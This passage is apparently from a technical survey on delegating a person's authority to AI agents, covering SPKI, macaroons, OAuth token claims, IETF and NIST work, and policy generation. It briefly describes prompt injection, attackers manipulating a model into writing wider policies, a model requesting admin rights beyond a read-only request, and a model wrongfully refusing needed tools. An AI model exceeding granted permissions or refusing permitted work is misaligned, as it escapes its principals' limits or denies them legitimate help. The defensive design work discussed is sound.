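For each request, the facility's software gives KeyNote the values of "action", "price" and "date". Blaze and colleagues think that choosing these attributes is perhaps the most important task in adding KeyNote to an application. For example, four bookings of 600 euros would each satisfy Alice's condition on price, but together they would cost 2,400 euros. To enforce the limit Alice intended on total spending, the facility would also have to supply the amount already spent, and the credential would have to test it. If Bob's agent used two facilities, they would have to pool their figures. KeyNote's answer is also only advisory, so the application can ignore it.

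In this work, "trust" has the narrow meaning that section 2 called permission. PolicyMaker could express, for instance, that a key is trusted to sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy distinguish this from trust in a person's character when they discuss the PGP web of trust. Alice's signature on Bob's key record means that she believes the key is his, not that she thinks he is honest. Like Christianson and Harbison, they also deny that trust is transitive.

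Trust between people can fall when they learn more, but in PolicyMaker and KeyNote an extra credential can never turn an approval into a refusal. If Alice hears that Bob left a dataset on a train, she may trust him less with the next one, yet a signed report of the loss would not make either system refuse a request it would otherwise approve. Blaze and colleagues defend this as prudent, because a request needs evidence in its favour and cannot succeed just because nobody has complained. The facility could still require a fresh certificate that Alice has not withdrawn the grant.

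Human judgement enters when someone writes the policy. The facility's manager has to decide whose credentials to accept, and on what subjects, based on beliefs about the issuers' competence. The engine applies those decisions without evaluating them.

### Reducing two certificates to one

SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, makes the checking more mechanical. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) explains that the software converts each authorisation certificate into five fields: the issuer, the subject who receives the authority, whether the subject may delegate it further, the authorisation itself, and the validity dates. The software can then combine two certificates into one.

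Suppose Alice signs a certificate for Bob, and Bob, who is in a hurry, signs a rather generous one for his agent.

| Field | Alice's certificate | Bob's certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Alice's key | Bob's key | Alice's key |
| Subject | Bob's key | His agent's key | His agent's key |
| May delegate further | Yes | No | No |
| Authorisation | Instrument time up to 2,000 euros | Microscope time up to 2,500 euros | Microscope time up to 2,000 euros |
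| Valid | 1 February to 31 March | 10 February to 30 April | 10 February to 31 March |

Before combining the certificates, the software checks that the subject of Alice's certificate is the issuer of Bob's, and that Alice allowed further delegation. It then keeps only what both certificates authorise, using the later start date and the earlier end date, so Bob's extra 500 euros and extra month have no effect. If nothing is left, the reduction fails. The rule that a grant can be narrowed but not widened when it is passed on is called attenuation.

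The software compares authorisations as lists, item by item, and an extra item makes a list narrower. Alice's list would be "instrument time, up to 2,000" and Bob's "instrument time, up to 2,500, microscope". If Bob put "microscope" before the price limit, the comparison would fail, even though a person could see that the two certificates are compatible. Alice and Bob therefore have to use the same terms in the same order.

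The facility still needs a reason to accept Alice's key, so it keeps a local entry with itself as the issuer and Alice's key as the subject. The entry allows her to authorise charges to her budget and to delegate that power. Together with the result in the table, it completes the chain of delegation from the facility to Bob's agent, so a 600-euro request in mid-February passes.

Bob's agent would present the certificates in the right order, so the facility would not need to search for them. The agent does not have to be trustworthy for this, since it cannot forge a missing certificate. Lampson and colleagues similarly say that gathering the evidence in their system can be complicated and involve distant machines, but a very simple algorithm can then check it.

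Alice could have avoided the second certificate by naming the agent's key herself, but she would then have to sign again whenever Bob replaced his agent. Ellison describes the same problem on a larger scale with a firewall protecting US military computers. If the firewall kept a list of everyone allowed through, it would also need rules about who could change each part of the list, and eventually it would reproduce the structure of the whole Defense Department. With certificates, the firewall could be small enough to hold in one hand, because it needs only one entry, for the Secretary of Defense, who delegates to subordinates, who delegate in turn.

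### Narrowing with hashes or signatures

Macaroons (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) achieve attenuation without public-key signatures. They use a keyed hash, a short string computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody else can feasibly produce it.

For example, Alice's university could issue her a macaroon for its data store. Writing H(key, text) for the keyed hash, the store and then Alice would compute:

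- h0 = H(store's secret key, random identifier)
- h1 = H(h0, "dataset = joint study")
- h2 = H(h1, "operation = read")
- h3 = H(h2, "date is no later than 31 March")

The store computes h0 and gives it to Alice with the identifier. She adds the three restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats, using each hash as the key for the next. She then sends Bob the identifier, the text of the restrictions, and h3, but not the earlier hashes. Bob can add a restriction for his agent by using h3 as the key for a fourth hash. He cannot remove "operation = read", because he would need h1 to build a chain without it, and he cannot compute h1 from h3.

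When the agent presents the macaroon, the store recomputes the chain from its own secret key and compares the last value with the one in the macaroon. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. Alice and Bob can both narrow the grant without contacting the store.

Only the store can do this check, because nobody else has its secret key. This works for the dataset, but the microscope facility could not verify a macaroon issued by Alice's university. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and say that macaroons' only real advantages over systems like SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption.

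A copied macaroon also works for whoever holds it, within its restrictions. Alice can reduce this risk by adding a caveat that requires fresh proof from another service. For example, the proof could show that the person behind the request has logged in at Bob's university as a member of the study.

Signed capability chains suit the facility better. A capability is a credential that lets its holder use a particular resource. Bucci and colleagues describe certificates that each name the recipient's public key, so only someone with the matching private key can use the capability or delegate it. Bob can sign such a certificate while offline, and it carries the whole delegation chain back to Alice. UCAN is a system of this kind, and Bucci and colleagues list it with SPKI and macaroons among delegation technologies appropriate for AI agents.

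Signing certificates and verifying long chains take more computation than hashing. This might matter to a service with thousands of requests per second, but probably not to a microscope facility. The certificates give the facility a record of which key passed the authority to which other key, whereas a macaroon's caveats do not by themselves show who added them.

### The confused deputy

A request can have a valid chain of signed statements and still misuse someone's authority. Bucci and colleagues retell an example from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In their version, Bob provides the compiler as a service, and users tell it which file to read and where to write the output. The service runs with Bob's permissions, so it can write to a log that contains billing information. Alice is only allowed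 to read the log, but she names it as her output file. The compiler overwrites the log and destroys the billing information.

The compiler is the confused deputy. It had permission to write to the log, and used that permission for someone who didn't.

Bob's agent could make the same mistake. Carol's agent might ask it to book some microscope time and supply the code for Alice's budget. Bob's agent has a valid chain for that budget, so the facility accepts the booking and Alice pays for Carol's work, even though none of the credentials is false.

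Bucci and colleagues trace the problem to separating the choice of a resource from the permission to use it. Carol's agent chose the budget, and Bob's agent supplied the permission. If Carol's agent had to supply a credential for the budget it named, the booking would fail, because Carol has no credential for Alice's budget. Capabilities do not automatically prevent this, because if Bob's agent holds one capability for several budgets, it still has to pick a budget by name. Bucci and colleagues say that the holder should first derive a narrower capability for the single resource it means to use, then present it with the request.

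### Seven properties of sharing

Bucci and colleagues judge delegation systems against Marc Stiegler's list of seven properties that people rely on when sharing things in the physical world.

| Property | What it would mean in the joint study |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | Bob can authorise a new agent without undue delay |
| Attenuated | Bob can give his agent 800 of the 2,000 euros |
| Chained | Bob's agent can pass on authority that it received from Bob |
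| Composable | One booking can combine Alice's permission to spend with the facility's permission for Bob to use the microscope |
| Revocable | Alice can end Bob's grant |
| Accountable | Alice can hold Bob responsible for what happens under her grant, and Bob can do the same with anyone he delegates to |
| Cross-organisation | The grant works even if the universities and the facility neither trust each other nor share information |

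Each party in a delegation chain is accountable to whoever delegated to it. Suppose Bob delegates to Carol, Carol delegates to Dave, and Dave misuses the dataset. Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice does not need to know who Dave is. This is less reassuring if the last delegate is an AI agent that existed for a few seconds. Bucci and colleagues think such an agent can never be responsible, and that responsibility has to fall on whoever gave it the task, or perhaps on the providers of its model and tools.

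### Whether Bob may pass the grant on

The "chained" property is the contentious one for Alice, because it could give Carol access. Bucci and colleagues think that bans on further delegation backfire, and they give an example of how a ban can weaken security. Alice lets Bob query and update a database but forbids him to delegate. Bob wants to run a program that only needs to query the database. Since he can't give the program a narrower permission, he gives it his own secret. The program can now update the database as well, and its actions are indistinguishable from Bob's in the log. Bucci and colleagues don't object to Alice stating a preference, which they think most people would honour unless they had a good reason not to. They also describe an experimental system that warned users when a delegation broke company policy but let them proceed if they gave a justification.

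The designers of SPKI had much the same argument in the 1990s. Some wanted no control over further delegation, because a person forbidden to delegate could still lend out their private key or sign requests for somebody else. Others wanted a yes-or-no setting. Ellison gives the example of the US Commerce Department authorising manufacturers to declare cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, and would issue a certificate only to reflect that agreement. If manufacturers could pass the authority on, having that authority would no longer show that an agreement existed.

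Another group wanted to set the maximum number of links in a chain. The designers rejected this because nobody could predict the right number. A person might always need one more link, for instance to give a laptop a temporary key. A limit on length also doesn't restrict how many people receive the authority at each step. The designers settled on the yes-or-no setting, assuming that people would value their private keys too much to lend them or that hardware would prevent copying. PolicyMaker instead let each verifier's policy cap the number of times it would defer to someone else.

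That assumption about private keys is weaker for AI agents. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models can keep a secret from someone who words a request cleverly enough. They mention a proposal by their editor, Alan Karp, to have a separate program without AI hold the secrets and use them for the agent. This would make the secrets harder to copy, but Bob's agent could still relay Carol's requests as its own unless the program recognised and blocked them.

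Alice's situation with the dataset is like the Commerce Department's. She chose Bob and has an understanding with him about confidentiality, but she has none with Carol. A ban on further delegation would not stop Bob's agent from forwarding the file, but the data store should then refuse Carol's agent, and Bob could not claim that Alice had allowed the sharing. A ban matters less to her for the 2,000 euros, because the most she can lose is the same whoever makes the booking. It therefore makes sense to decide for each grant whether to allow further delegation.

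Limiting the number of links does not give Alice what she wants, though. If her certificate for the dataset names Bob and forbids further delegation, he cannot authorise his own agent. If it allows one more link, he can authorise Carol's agent instead. SPKI identifies both agents by their keys, and a key alone does not show whose agent holds it. Alice would need a rule that Bob may delegate only to agents acting for him, and the data store would need a signed statement from Bob that a particular key belongs to such an agent. Bob could sign that statement for Carol's agent, but it would be false and Alice would have his signature on it.

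## Credentials that carry a person's authority to an agent

The certificates in the last section only work if Alice and Bob each have a signing key, and few people knowingly have one. Web services usually have a server sign instead. Alice tells the server, where she already has an account, what her agent may do, and the server signs a token for the agent. OAuth, the framework in the photo-printing example, works this way, and much of the current work on AI agents builds on it.

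### From Alice's consent to an access token

Suppose Alice wants her own agent to edit the study's calendar and read the dataset, both of which her university hosts. The usual OAuth procedure has five steps.

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the university's authorisation server, which issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Alice signs in, reads the list and approves it.
3. The server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
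4. The agent contacts the server directly, proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent presents the access token with each request it makes.

Somebody who copied the code on its way through the browser would fail the identity check in the fourth step.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) recommend this procedure when a user delegates to an agent. Their *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They want users to sign in with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and agents to identify themselves with credentials that soon expire. They consider fixed API keys unsuitable for agents, partly because the keys are hard to replace.

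The access token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named values called claims. The data store can check the signature itself. If only the authorisation server can interpret the token, the store has to query that server to check what the token permits and whether it is still active.

### Naming the agent as well as Alice

If the only name in the token were Alice's, the data store could not tell her agent's requests from her own. Jones and colleagues therefore define an extra claim, "act", for the party that is acting. A token for Alice's agent might look like this:

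```
{
  "iss":       "https://login.alice-uni.example",
  "sub":       "alice@alice-uni.example",
  "act":       { "sub": "https://agents.example/alice-study" },
  "client_id": "agents-example",
  "aud":       "https://data.alice-uni.example",
  "scope":     "read:study-dataset",
  "nbf":       1802250000,
  "exp":       1802253600,
  "cnf":       { "jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's public key" }
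}
```

| Claim | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The university's server issued the token |
| sub (subject) | The authority is Alice's |
| act (actor) | Her agent is the one using it |
| client_id | The agent runs on software that a hosting company registered with the server |
| aud (audience) | The data store is the only service that should accept the token |
| scope | The agent may read the study's dataset |
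| nbf, exp (not before, expires) | The token works from 9 to 10 a.m. on 10 February, counted in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| cnf (confirmation) | Whoever presents the token must prove possession of this key |

Without the last claim this would be a bearer token, which works for anyone who gets hold of a copy.

Three claims in the token above identify somebody or something and are easy to confuse. The token uses them as McGuinness (2026) proposes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, with "client_id" for the registered software, "sub" for the person who authorises and "act" for the agent that exercises the authority. A company that hosts agents for thousands of customers might register its software only once, so all those agents could share one "client_id". McGuinness says existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token,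 so each deployment uses its own conventions.

The agent can obtain this token through token exchange. It sends the authorisation server one token that represents Alice and another that represents itself, and the server combines them. If the agent sends only Alice's token, Jones and colleagues note, the result can only be impersonation, not delegation. Alice's token can also contain a "may_act" claim identifying who may act for her, so the server can refuse anyone else.

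Alice's agent should request a separate token for the calendar. A single token to read and edit across both services would grant each permission on each service, including the right to edit the dataset. Jones and colleagues describe this as the Cartesian product of the scopes and the services, and they advise software to be sparing in what it requests.

If Alice's agent gives part of the job to a specialist agent, the specialist obtains a new token that names it as the current actor. The server moves Alice's agent into a second "act" claim nested inside the first. Jones and colleagues require the data store to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. This record is weaker than a chain of signed capabilities, in which each party signs its own link, because the server writes the whole history and the earlier actors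 sign none of it.

### A grant that Alice signs herself

The data store still has only the university's statement that Alice agreed to any of this. In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed adding the user's signature. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that many websites use to let people sign in with an account from elsewhere. The server that confirms who has signed in is called the OpenID provider, and in Alice's case, her university would naturally run it.

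Alice first signs in to the provider and registers her agent there. The company that supplies the agent could register it in the background when she creates it. She then issues a grant, after which the agent has three tokens.

The first is Alice's ordinary ID token, which the provider signs and which contains information about her. South and colleagues leave it unchanged.

The second is an ID token for the agent. It contains at least a unique identifier, and can also describe the agent's capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems. South and colleagues show why this could matter with the example of a doctor who uses an agent to recommend diagnoses. The agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials, and the portal gives it every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without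 the video. It adds a standard caveat that it didn't use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the caveat. If an ID token had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

The third is the delegation token, which Alice signs. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a hash of each, and states what the agent may do and until when. It can include a short description of the agent's goal, an address where a service can check whether Alice has withdrawn the grant, and another where services can log what the agent does. South and colleagues say that any service that trusts the provider can verify the delegation token.

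That last step requires more than the paper spells out. An ordinary ID token identifies Alice but doesn't normally contain a public key for her, so a service that receives her signature needs another way to learn which key is hers. The provider could publish the key or add it to the ID token. Someone would also have to give Alice a key and keep it safe for her. If the company that hosts her agent did this, it could sign grants in her name.

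A smaller difficulty is that each hash matches only one ID token, and a provider typically issues a new token each time someone signs in. If Alice wants a grant to last until 31 March, the delegation token needs either an ID token that lasts until then or a more durable reference to her account.

### The same grant as a verifiable credential

South and colleagues also consider using the verifiable credentials of Sporny and colleagues, either instead of OpenID Connect or alongside it. Alice, or an organisation, would sign a set of claims about the agent, and the agent could present those claims directly to whoever needs them. No single provider would have to issue and validate everything, which suits Alice and Bob because their universities run separate sign-in systems.

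Verifiable credentials can also be better for privacy than tokens from a central provider, which may be able to log where people use the tokens and connect their activity across services. With selective disclosure, the holder reveals only some of the claims in a credential. Bob's agent might show the microscope facility that its principal works at a partner university without revealing his name. This would not be useful with Alice's agent, which has to confirm that the principal is Bob.

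The main argument for OpenID Connect, according to South and colleagues, is that it already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient. Verifiable credentials need more work to do the same at scale, particularly if every check requires a new signature verification or a blockchain query. Businesses may also prefer to add credentials to their existing sign-in systems rather than replace those systems.

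South and colleagues therefore expect mixtures of the two systems to be the most practical. An agent's ID token could contain a verifiable credential with detailed information about the agent, and services that don't understand the credential could still use the token. Alternatively, a verifiable credential could contain the user's ID token and the delegation token. South and colleagues leave the details of converting between the two systems to future work.

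Whichever system Alice and Bob use, someone whom Alice's agent already accepts has to confirm that a certain key or account is Bob's.

### Checking what Bob's agent presents

Suppose Bob uses the three-token design, with his university as the provider. His agent asks Alice's agent for the dataset and presents Bob's ID token, its own ID token and the delegation token. Alice's agent could check them in this order.

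1. It checks the signatures. In this example the provider has signed both ID tokens and Bob has signed the delegation token.
2. It looks for a trust anchor. Alice or her software must already have decided to accept Bob's university as a source for who Bob is.
3. It checks the link between the person and the agent, by computing a hash of each ID token and comparing the results with the hashes in the delegation token.
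4. It compares the request with the scope. If Bob allowed his agent to request study data and book instrument time, the request fits. It also checks that the delegation token is valid for this recipient.
5. It checks the dates on all three tokens.
6. It checks the status of the grant, by asking the address in the delegation token whether Bob has withdrawn it.
7. It asks for proof that the sender holds the private key that belongs to the agent's ID token.

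Without the second check, an impostor could set up a provider, issue a flawless ID token for "Bob" and pass all the others.

Without the third check, another agent could pass the other checks by presenting Bob's real delegation token together with its own real ID token.

The last check could be the random challenge from section 1, but that takes an extra exchange of messages. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent signs a small proof for each message. The proof contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity token. A thief who copied the proof could not use it with another recipient that checks whom it was intended for. To stop the thief sending it to Alice's agent again, her agent has to remember each proof's identifier until the proof expires.

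A request with several credentials can also fail in several places, and different layers of software report different errors depending on which credential is missing. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Yuning Jiang presented a draft on handling these failures. One participant asked whether an attacker could learn about the system from common status messages. For example, if Alice's agent replied that Bob's delegation was valid but the key was wrong, an honest agent could fix the problem, but a thief would learn that the stolen token was still valid.

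### The IETF's identity system for agents

A draft by Kasselman and colleagues at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta covers the whole life of these credentials. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent as a workload, the engineering term for running software that does some job. Companies already have ways to identify workloads, so AIMS combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol for AI.

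In the July 2026 version, each agent gets one identifier, an address such as `spiffe://alice-uni.example/agents/alice-study`. SPIFFE is a widely used system for naming workloads and issuing them credentials. Before issuing a credential, the system can check where the agent is running and whether anyone has altered its software. The credential ties the identifier to a key and expires quickly, so the system keeps replacing it automatically. OAuth then controls what the agent may do for its user.

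One of several rules relevant to Alice and Bob is that the language model inside an agent must not have access to the agent's credentials. This is similar to Alan Karp's proposal to have a separate program hold them.

Kasselman and colleagues also distinguish a user's confirmation in a chat from authorisation. When Bob told his agent in a chat window to go ahead, that alone would not have counted as authorisation. The agent would have had to turn his answer into a grant from the authorisation server, which might send an approval request to his phone. They acknowledge that this part may need more design work, because the existing protocol is a poor fit when an agent needs an answer mid-task.

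Transaction tokens also limit the damage when a token leaks inside a service. An access token usually covers more than one transaction, so an attacker who finds one in a log file could use it for a larger payment. The microscope facility's software could exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to one booking at 600 euros, which would be useless if anyone changed the amount.

If Alice's agent needs something from another organisation, it can exchange its university token for a signed grant, then present the grant to that organisation's authorisation server and receive a new access token. This works only if that server accepts grants from Alice's university, and the microscope facility's server may not.

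The July version does not cover how to turn a task into a list of permissions, although Alice would naturally give her agent a task, such as "run the joint study". It also leaves each organisation to define its own policies and decide how to check compliance with them. It allows agents to act for a user, for another system or for themselves, but provides no way to record that one user trusts another or to combine two users' permissions.

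According to the IETF's record of the draft, the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has since adopted it and, in September 2026, replaced the individual draft with its own document, *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*. Adoption makes the text a starting point for the group but does not make AIMS a standard.

### What NIST has done so far

NIST is considering the same problem for organisations that deploy agents. On 5 February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence released a concept paper for a possible project on identifying and authorising software agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments until 2 April on what is new about agents, which standards and technologies people use or plan to use, and how to reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads manipulates it into doing something else.

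Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST received more than 600 responses. NIST has drawn on them for two blog posts. In August, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) argued that agents need the same identity foundations as people and workloads. NIST says many of the security problems raised in the comments have troubled identity systems for decades.

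*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post published on 27 October, lists ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have an identity separate from its user's and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's own decisions, and the agent should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

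The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis, and links to a summary of responses. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

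### Whether the existing standards are enough

*Assembly Required*, an IDPro article by one of the AIMS authors, argues that the industry has the standards it needs but has not put them together, which it calls "an assembly gap". OAuth, SPIFFE and other standards already work on a very large scale, the author says, yet each new proposal for agent identity seemed to start from scratch, down to the token format. New security protocols tend to repeat old mistakes, and users of different protocols cannot easily work with each other.

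Even supporters of the draft have found it hard to see how its parts fit together. At a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer backed the work but said it felt more like a "shopping list of standards", and asked whether the workload standards were enough on their own or needed OAuth for essential parts. Another participant asked for specific examples of delegation. At the July meeting, one person opposed adopting the draft at that stage, saying it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload.

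Additions to the draft's approach are closing part of the gap. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for companies that host many agents per customer. The hosting platform signs a grant for each agent, which has a unique identifier that is never reused, and an authorisation server only has to decide once whether to trust the platform. The extension is fairly small, which supports the case for assembly.

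Delegation across organisations is harder. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms suit a small number of delegations within a single trust domain, meaning a set of systems under common control. When agents pass authority to other agents, some in other organisations, Reece thinks current tokens do not adequately express, limit or verify what each agent may do. Karthik Rampalli described a related problem at the July meeting. An agent may let the helper agents it starts use its credentials, so a service cannot tell which of them made a request.

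A more radical answer is to stop basing the decision on the agent's identity. Blaze argued for much the same thing in 1996, and the capability chains in the last section work this way. The verifier does not need to know what kind of agent holds a key or who registered it.

This is convincing for the 600-euro booking, because Alice has limited how much the holder of the key can spend, and the facility needs proof of her permission much more than a description of the agent. But Alice wants only agents that act for Bob to read the dataset, and a key alone does not show whom an agent acts for. Names also help when something has gone wrong and Alice wants to know whom to ask.

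The two sides therefore agree more than their slogans suggest. Kasselman and colleagues distinguish identifying an agent from authorising it, and they expect their draft to reveal gaps that need new standards. Their approach makes sense inside Alice's university, which already has staff accounts and an authorisation server. It is less complete for Alice and Bob, who need a grant that works across two universities and a facility that may have no agreement with each other.

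### What Alice's agent learns about Bob

If Bob's agent passes all seven checks, Alice's agent has good evidence that Bob's university recognises him, that he authorised an agent to request study data, and that the sender is that agent. This is a great improvement on February's message.

Bob's delegation token doesn't establish whether Alice wants him to have the dataset. Whatever he writes in it, her agent still needs that permission from her.

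South and colleagues say that mutual authentication lets agents trust each other's "intentions, capabilities, and authority". In one of their examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a patient's claim, and each verifies that the other represents its organisation. This check can establish authority, and a signed description of an agent's capabilities is at least some evidence about them. But it doesn't establish intentions, because the goal written in a token may not be the real one, and a dishonest principal can also delegate validly to an agent.

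The token that Alice's own agent carries doesn't help either. It identifies Alice and her agent and permits reading the dataset, but it doesn't identify Bob. The closest thing in OAuth is the "may_act" claim, which Alice's university could include in a token to authorize Bob's agent to act for her. Bob's agent might then be able to exchange that token for an access token to the data store.

This would get the file to Bob's agent, but it would wrongly describe that agent as Alice's representative. Alice and Bob want each agent to represent its own principal. The claim also contains only the identity of the permitted actor. Jones and colleagues say that an expiry date has no meaning inside it, so Alice could not use it to give Bob's agent a separate deadline. The claim would also still record a permission, which Alice might give to someone she doesn't trust.

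If a stranger at Bob's university sends Alice's agent a similar request, using a real account, a properly registered agent and a signed delegation token, all seven checks succeed again. Unless Alice has told her agent something about Bob, it can tell her collaborator from the stranger only by name.

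## Turning a person's decision into precise terms

Suppose Alice tells her agent, "Let Bob's agent help with the study." Her agent now has Alice's decision about Bob, which no credential from Bob's side could supply. But before anyone can sign or check a permission, somebody has to work out what "help" covers.

| Question | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent change the dataset? | No, only read it | Yes, it may correct errors |
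| May a copy leave Alice's university? | No | Yes |
| What may it do with the calendar? | See when people are free | Move meetings |
| What may it buy? | Microscope time | Anything the study needs |
| What does the 2,000 euros limit? | All purchases together | Each purchase |
| Which agent does she mean? | The one Bob uses now | Any agent Bob uses later |

Each of these six questions has two mutually exclusive answers, so these questions alone give 64 different permissions. Alice and Bob know some of the answers from their video call, but her agent has only this sentence and her email, which doesn't specify what kind of limit the 2,000 euros is.

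Surapani and colleagues describe such a sentence as a goal. To enforce it, a system would need explicit limits on the operations, the objects, the recipients, the period and how far the agent may delegate. The goal also leaves the agent free to choose among methods that may need different permissions. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an assistant could process records on local machines or with a hosted service, and that using the hosted service discloses the records to another company.

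### Limits on tasks and limits on resources

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting its resources. A task limit specifies what the agent may do, such as "run the statistics for the joint study." A resource limit specifies which data, tools and services it may use or change, such as "read this dataset and nothing else in the data store."

Resource limits are easier to enforce than task limits because most resources are separate, named things that an administrator can list. An ordinary program can then compare each request with the list without knowing why the agent made it. If the data store treats the dataset as read-only for Bob's agent, it will refuse any change, even if somebody has tricked the agent into trying to make one. To enforce the task limit, a program would have to watch a series of actions and judge whether they amounted to statistics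 for this study.

Attenuation is harder for tasks too. A program can calculate that 800 euros is less than 2,000, but a person has to specify whether "check the analysis" is narrower than "run the analysis". *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for delegating to agents, leaves such rankings to each field of application.

A list of resources omits the reason for the permission. Alice is happy for Bob's agent to read the dataset for the joint study. If her policy permits reading without stating that purpose, it allows the agent to read the data for a competing paper too. The list can also be too narrow. If the analysis needs a calibration file that nobody listed, her policy blocks it even though reading it would serve her purpose.

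Alice can express some of her purpose through added limits, such as requiring the analysis to run inside the data store and naming the people who may receive the results. She can also write "for the joint study only" in the credential. That wording would help a person settle a dispute later, but the data store could not check whether a request complied with it.

Some permissions depend on values that nobody knows in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of transferring a quarter of one bank balance to another account. No fixed scope can express this, so the user has to permit transfers more generally. The paper proposes treating the task itself as the authorisation. Servers would allow only the actions needed to carry it out, and no permission would remain afterwards. This suits an instruction as concrete as the bank transfer, but an instruction like "help with the study" does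 not specify which actions it requires.

### From plain language to a policy that Alice reviews

South and colleagues think natural language is too ambiguous to enforce on its own, but much easier for people to write than formal rules. They therefore suggest using both:

1. Alice writes what she wants in ordinary language.
2. A language model that can look up the actual resources turns her text into a structured policy.
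3. Alice reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces it.

For the joint study, the result might be:

```
Grant to:     the agent that holds Bob's registered agent key
Dataset:      joint study, read only, no download
Calendar:     joint study, view and add meetings
Spending:     microscope time, 2,000 euros in total
Valid until:  31 March
Forbidden:    all other datasets and budgets
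Otherwise:    ask Alice
```

Because of the last line, Alice doesn't have to foresee every case. South and colleagues recommend combining fixed rules with such questions, but they warn that people who get too many questions start approving requests without reviewing them properly.

The model can also make mistakes that a reviewer misses. In an example from South and colleagues, a user gives an agent access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones, and the model blocks a folder called "financials2023". If salary figures were in a folder called "misc", the user would have to notice that "misc" was missing from the blocked list. South and colleagues expect such omissions to become harder to notice as policies grow. They also mention that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing a wider policy than the user intended, and that a correct policy can become outdated when new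 resources appear.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case at the company in which its model, Claude, mistranslated a request for read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

The party receiving a request can help by stating how it understood the terms. South and colleagues imagine a project management agent that sends a plain-English request to an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies that it understands the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that interpretation. Bob's agent could send Alice's agent a similar reply before accessing the data.

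A review is also more useful if Alice can change her mind. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, then examines five commercial agents. Few of the research systems let users edit or revoke a permission, while most of the commercial agents do. However, the commercial agents' only alternative to constant requests tends to be an AI safeguard that users cannot always control.

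### Letting a model match permissions to a task

A second model could check whether the permissions fit the task. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) propose an authorisation server that receives the user's original words through a trusted intermediary. When the agent requests access to a tool, the server compares the request with those words and refuses anything the task does not need.

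For their experiment, El Helou and colleagues collected the tools of 12 real servers, including GitHub's and Wikipedia's. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of these tools without asking for them directly. They then mixed requests for the right tools with requests for wrong ones, most of which came from the same server as the right tool. GPT-4o judged each request using the task and the tool's name and description.

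| Tools the task needs | Correct judgements | Needed tools that the model approved | Approved tools that the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The errors add up, since one wrongful refusal can stop a whole task. For tasks with three tools, the rate of wrongful refusals reached 78 per cent. The model did better on a public collection of tasks, where it approved 86 per cent of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues attribute this to clearer wording, because many of those tasks listed actions that each corresponded to one tool.

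GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) makes some progress by training a model to give narrower permissions to the agents that help it. In one case, the main agent must decide whether a reported boundary change is justified. It divides the work between an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model limits each one to the tools and files for its part, and they still complete the task. This single illustrative case shows that narrow permissions can work, but not how often they do.

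However, even a better model could not tell from Alice's sentence whether Bob's agent may download the dataset if she has never thought about it, because she has not made that decision.

### Predicting what Alice would say

Another approach is to learn from people's earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool. They could always allow it, allow it this time, refuse it this time or always refuse it. Five of the questions included data that the tool did not need, and every question carried a warning that this was possible.

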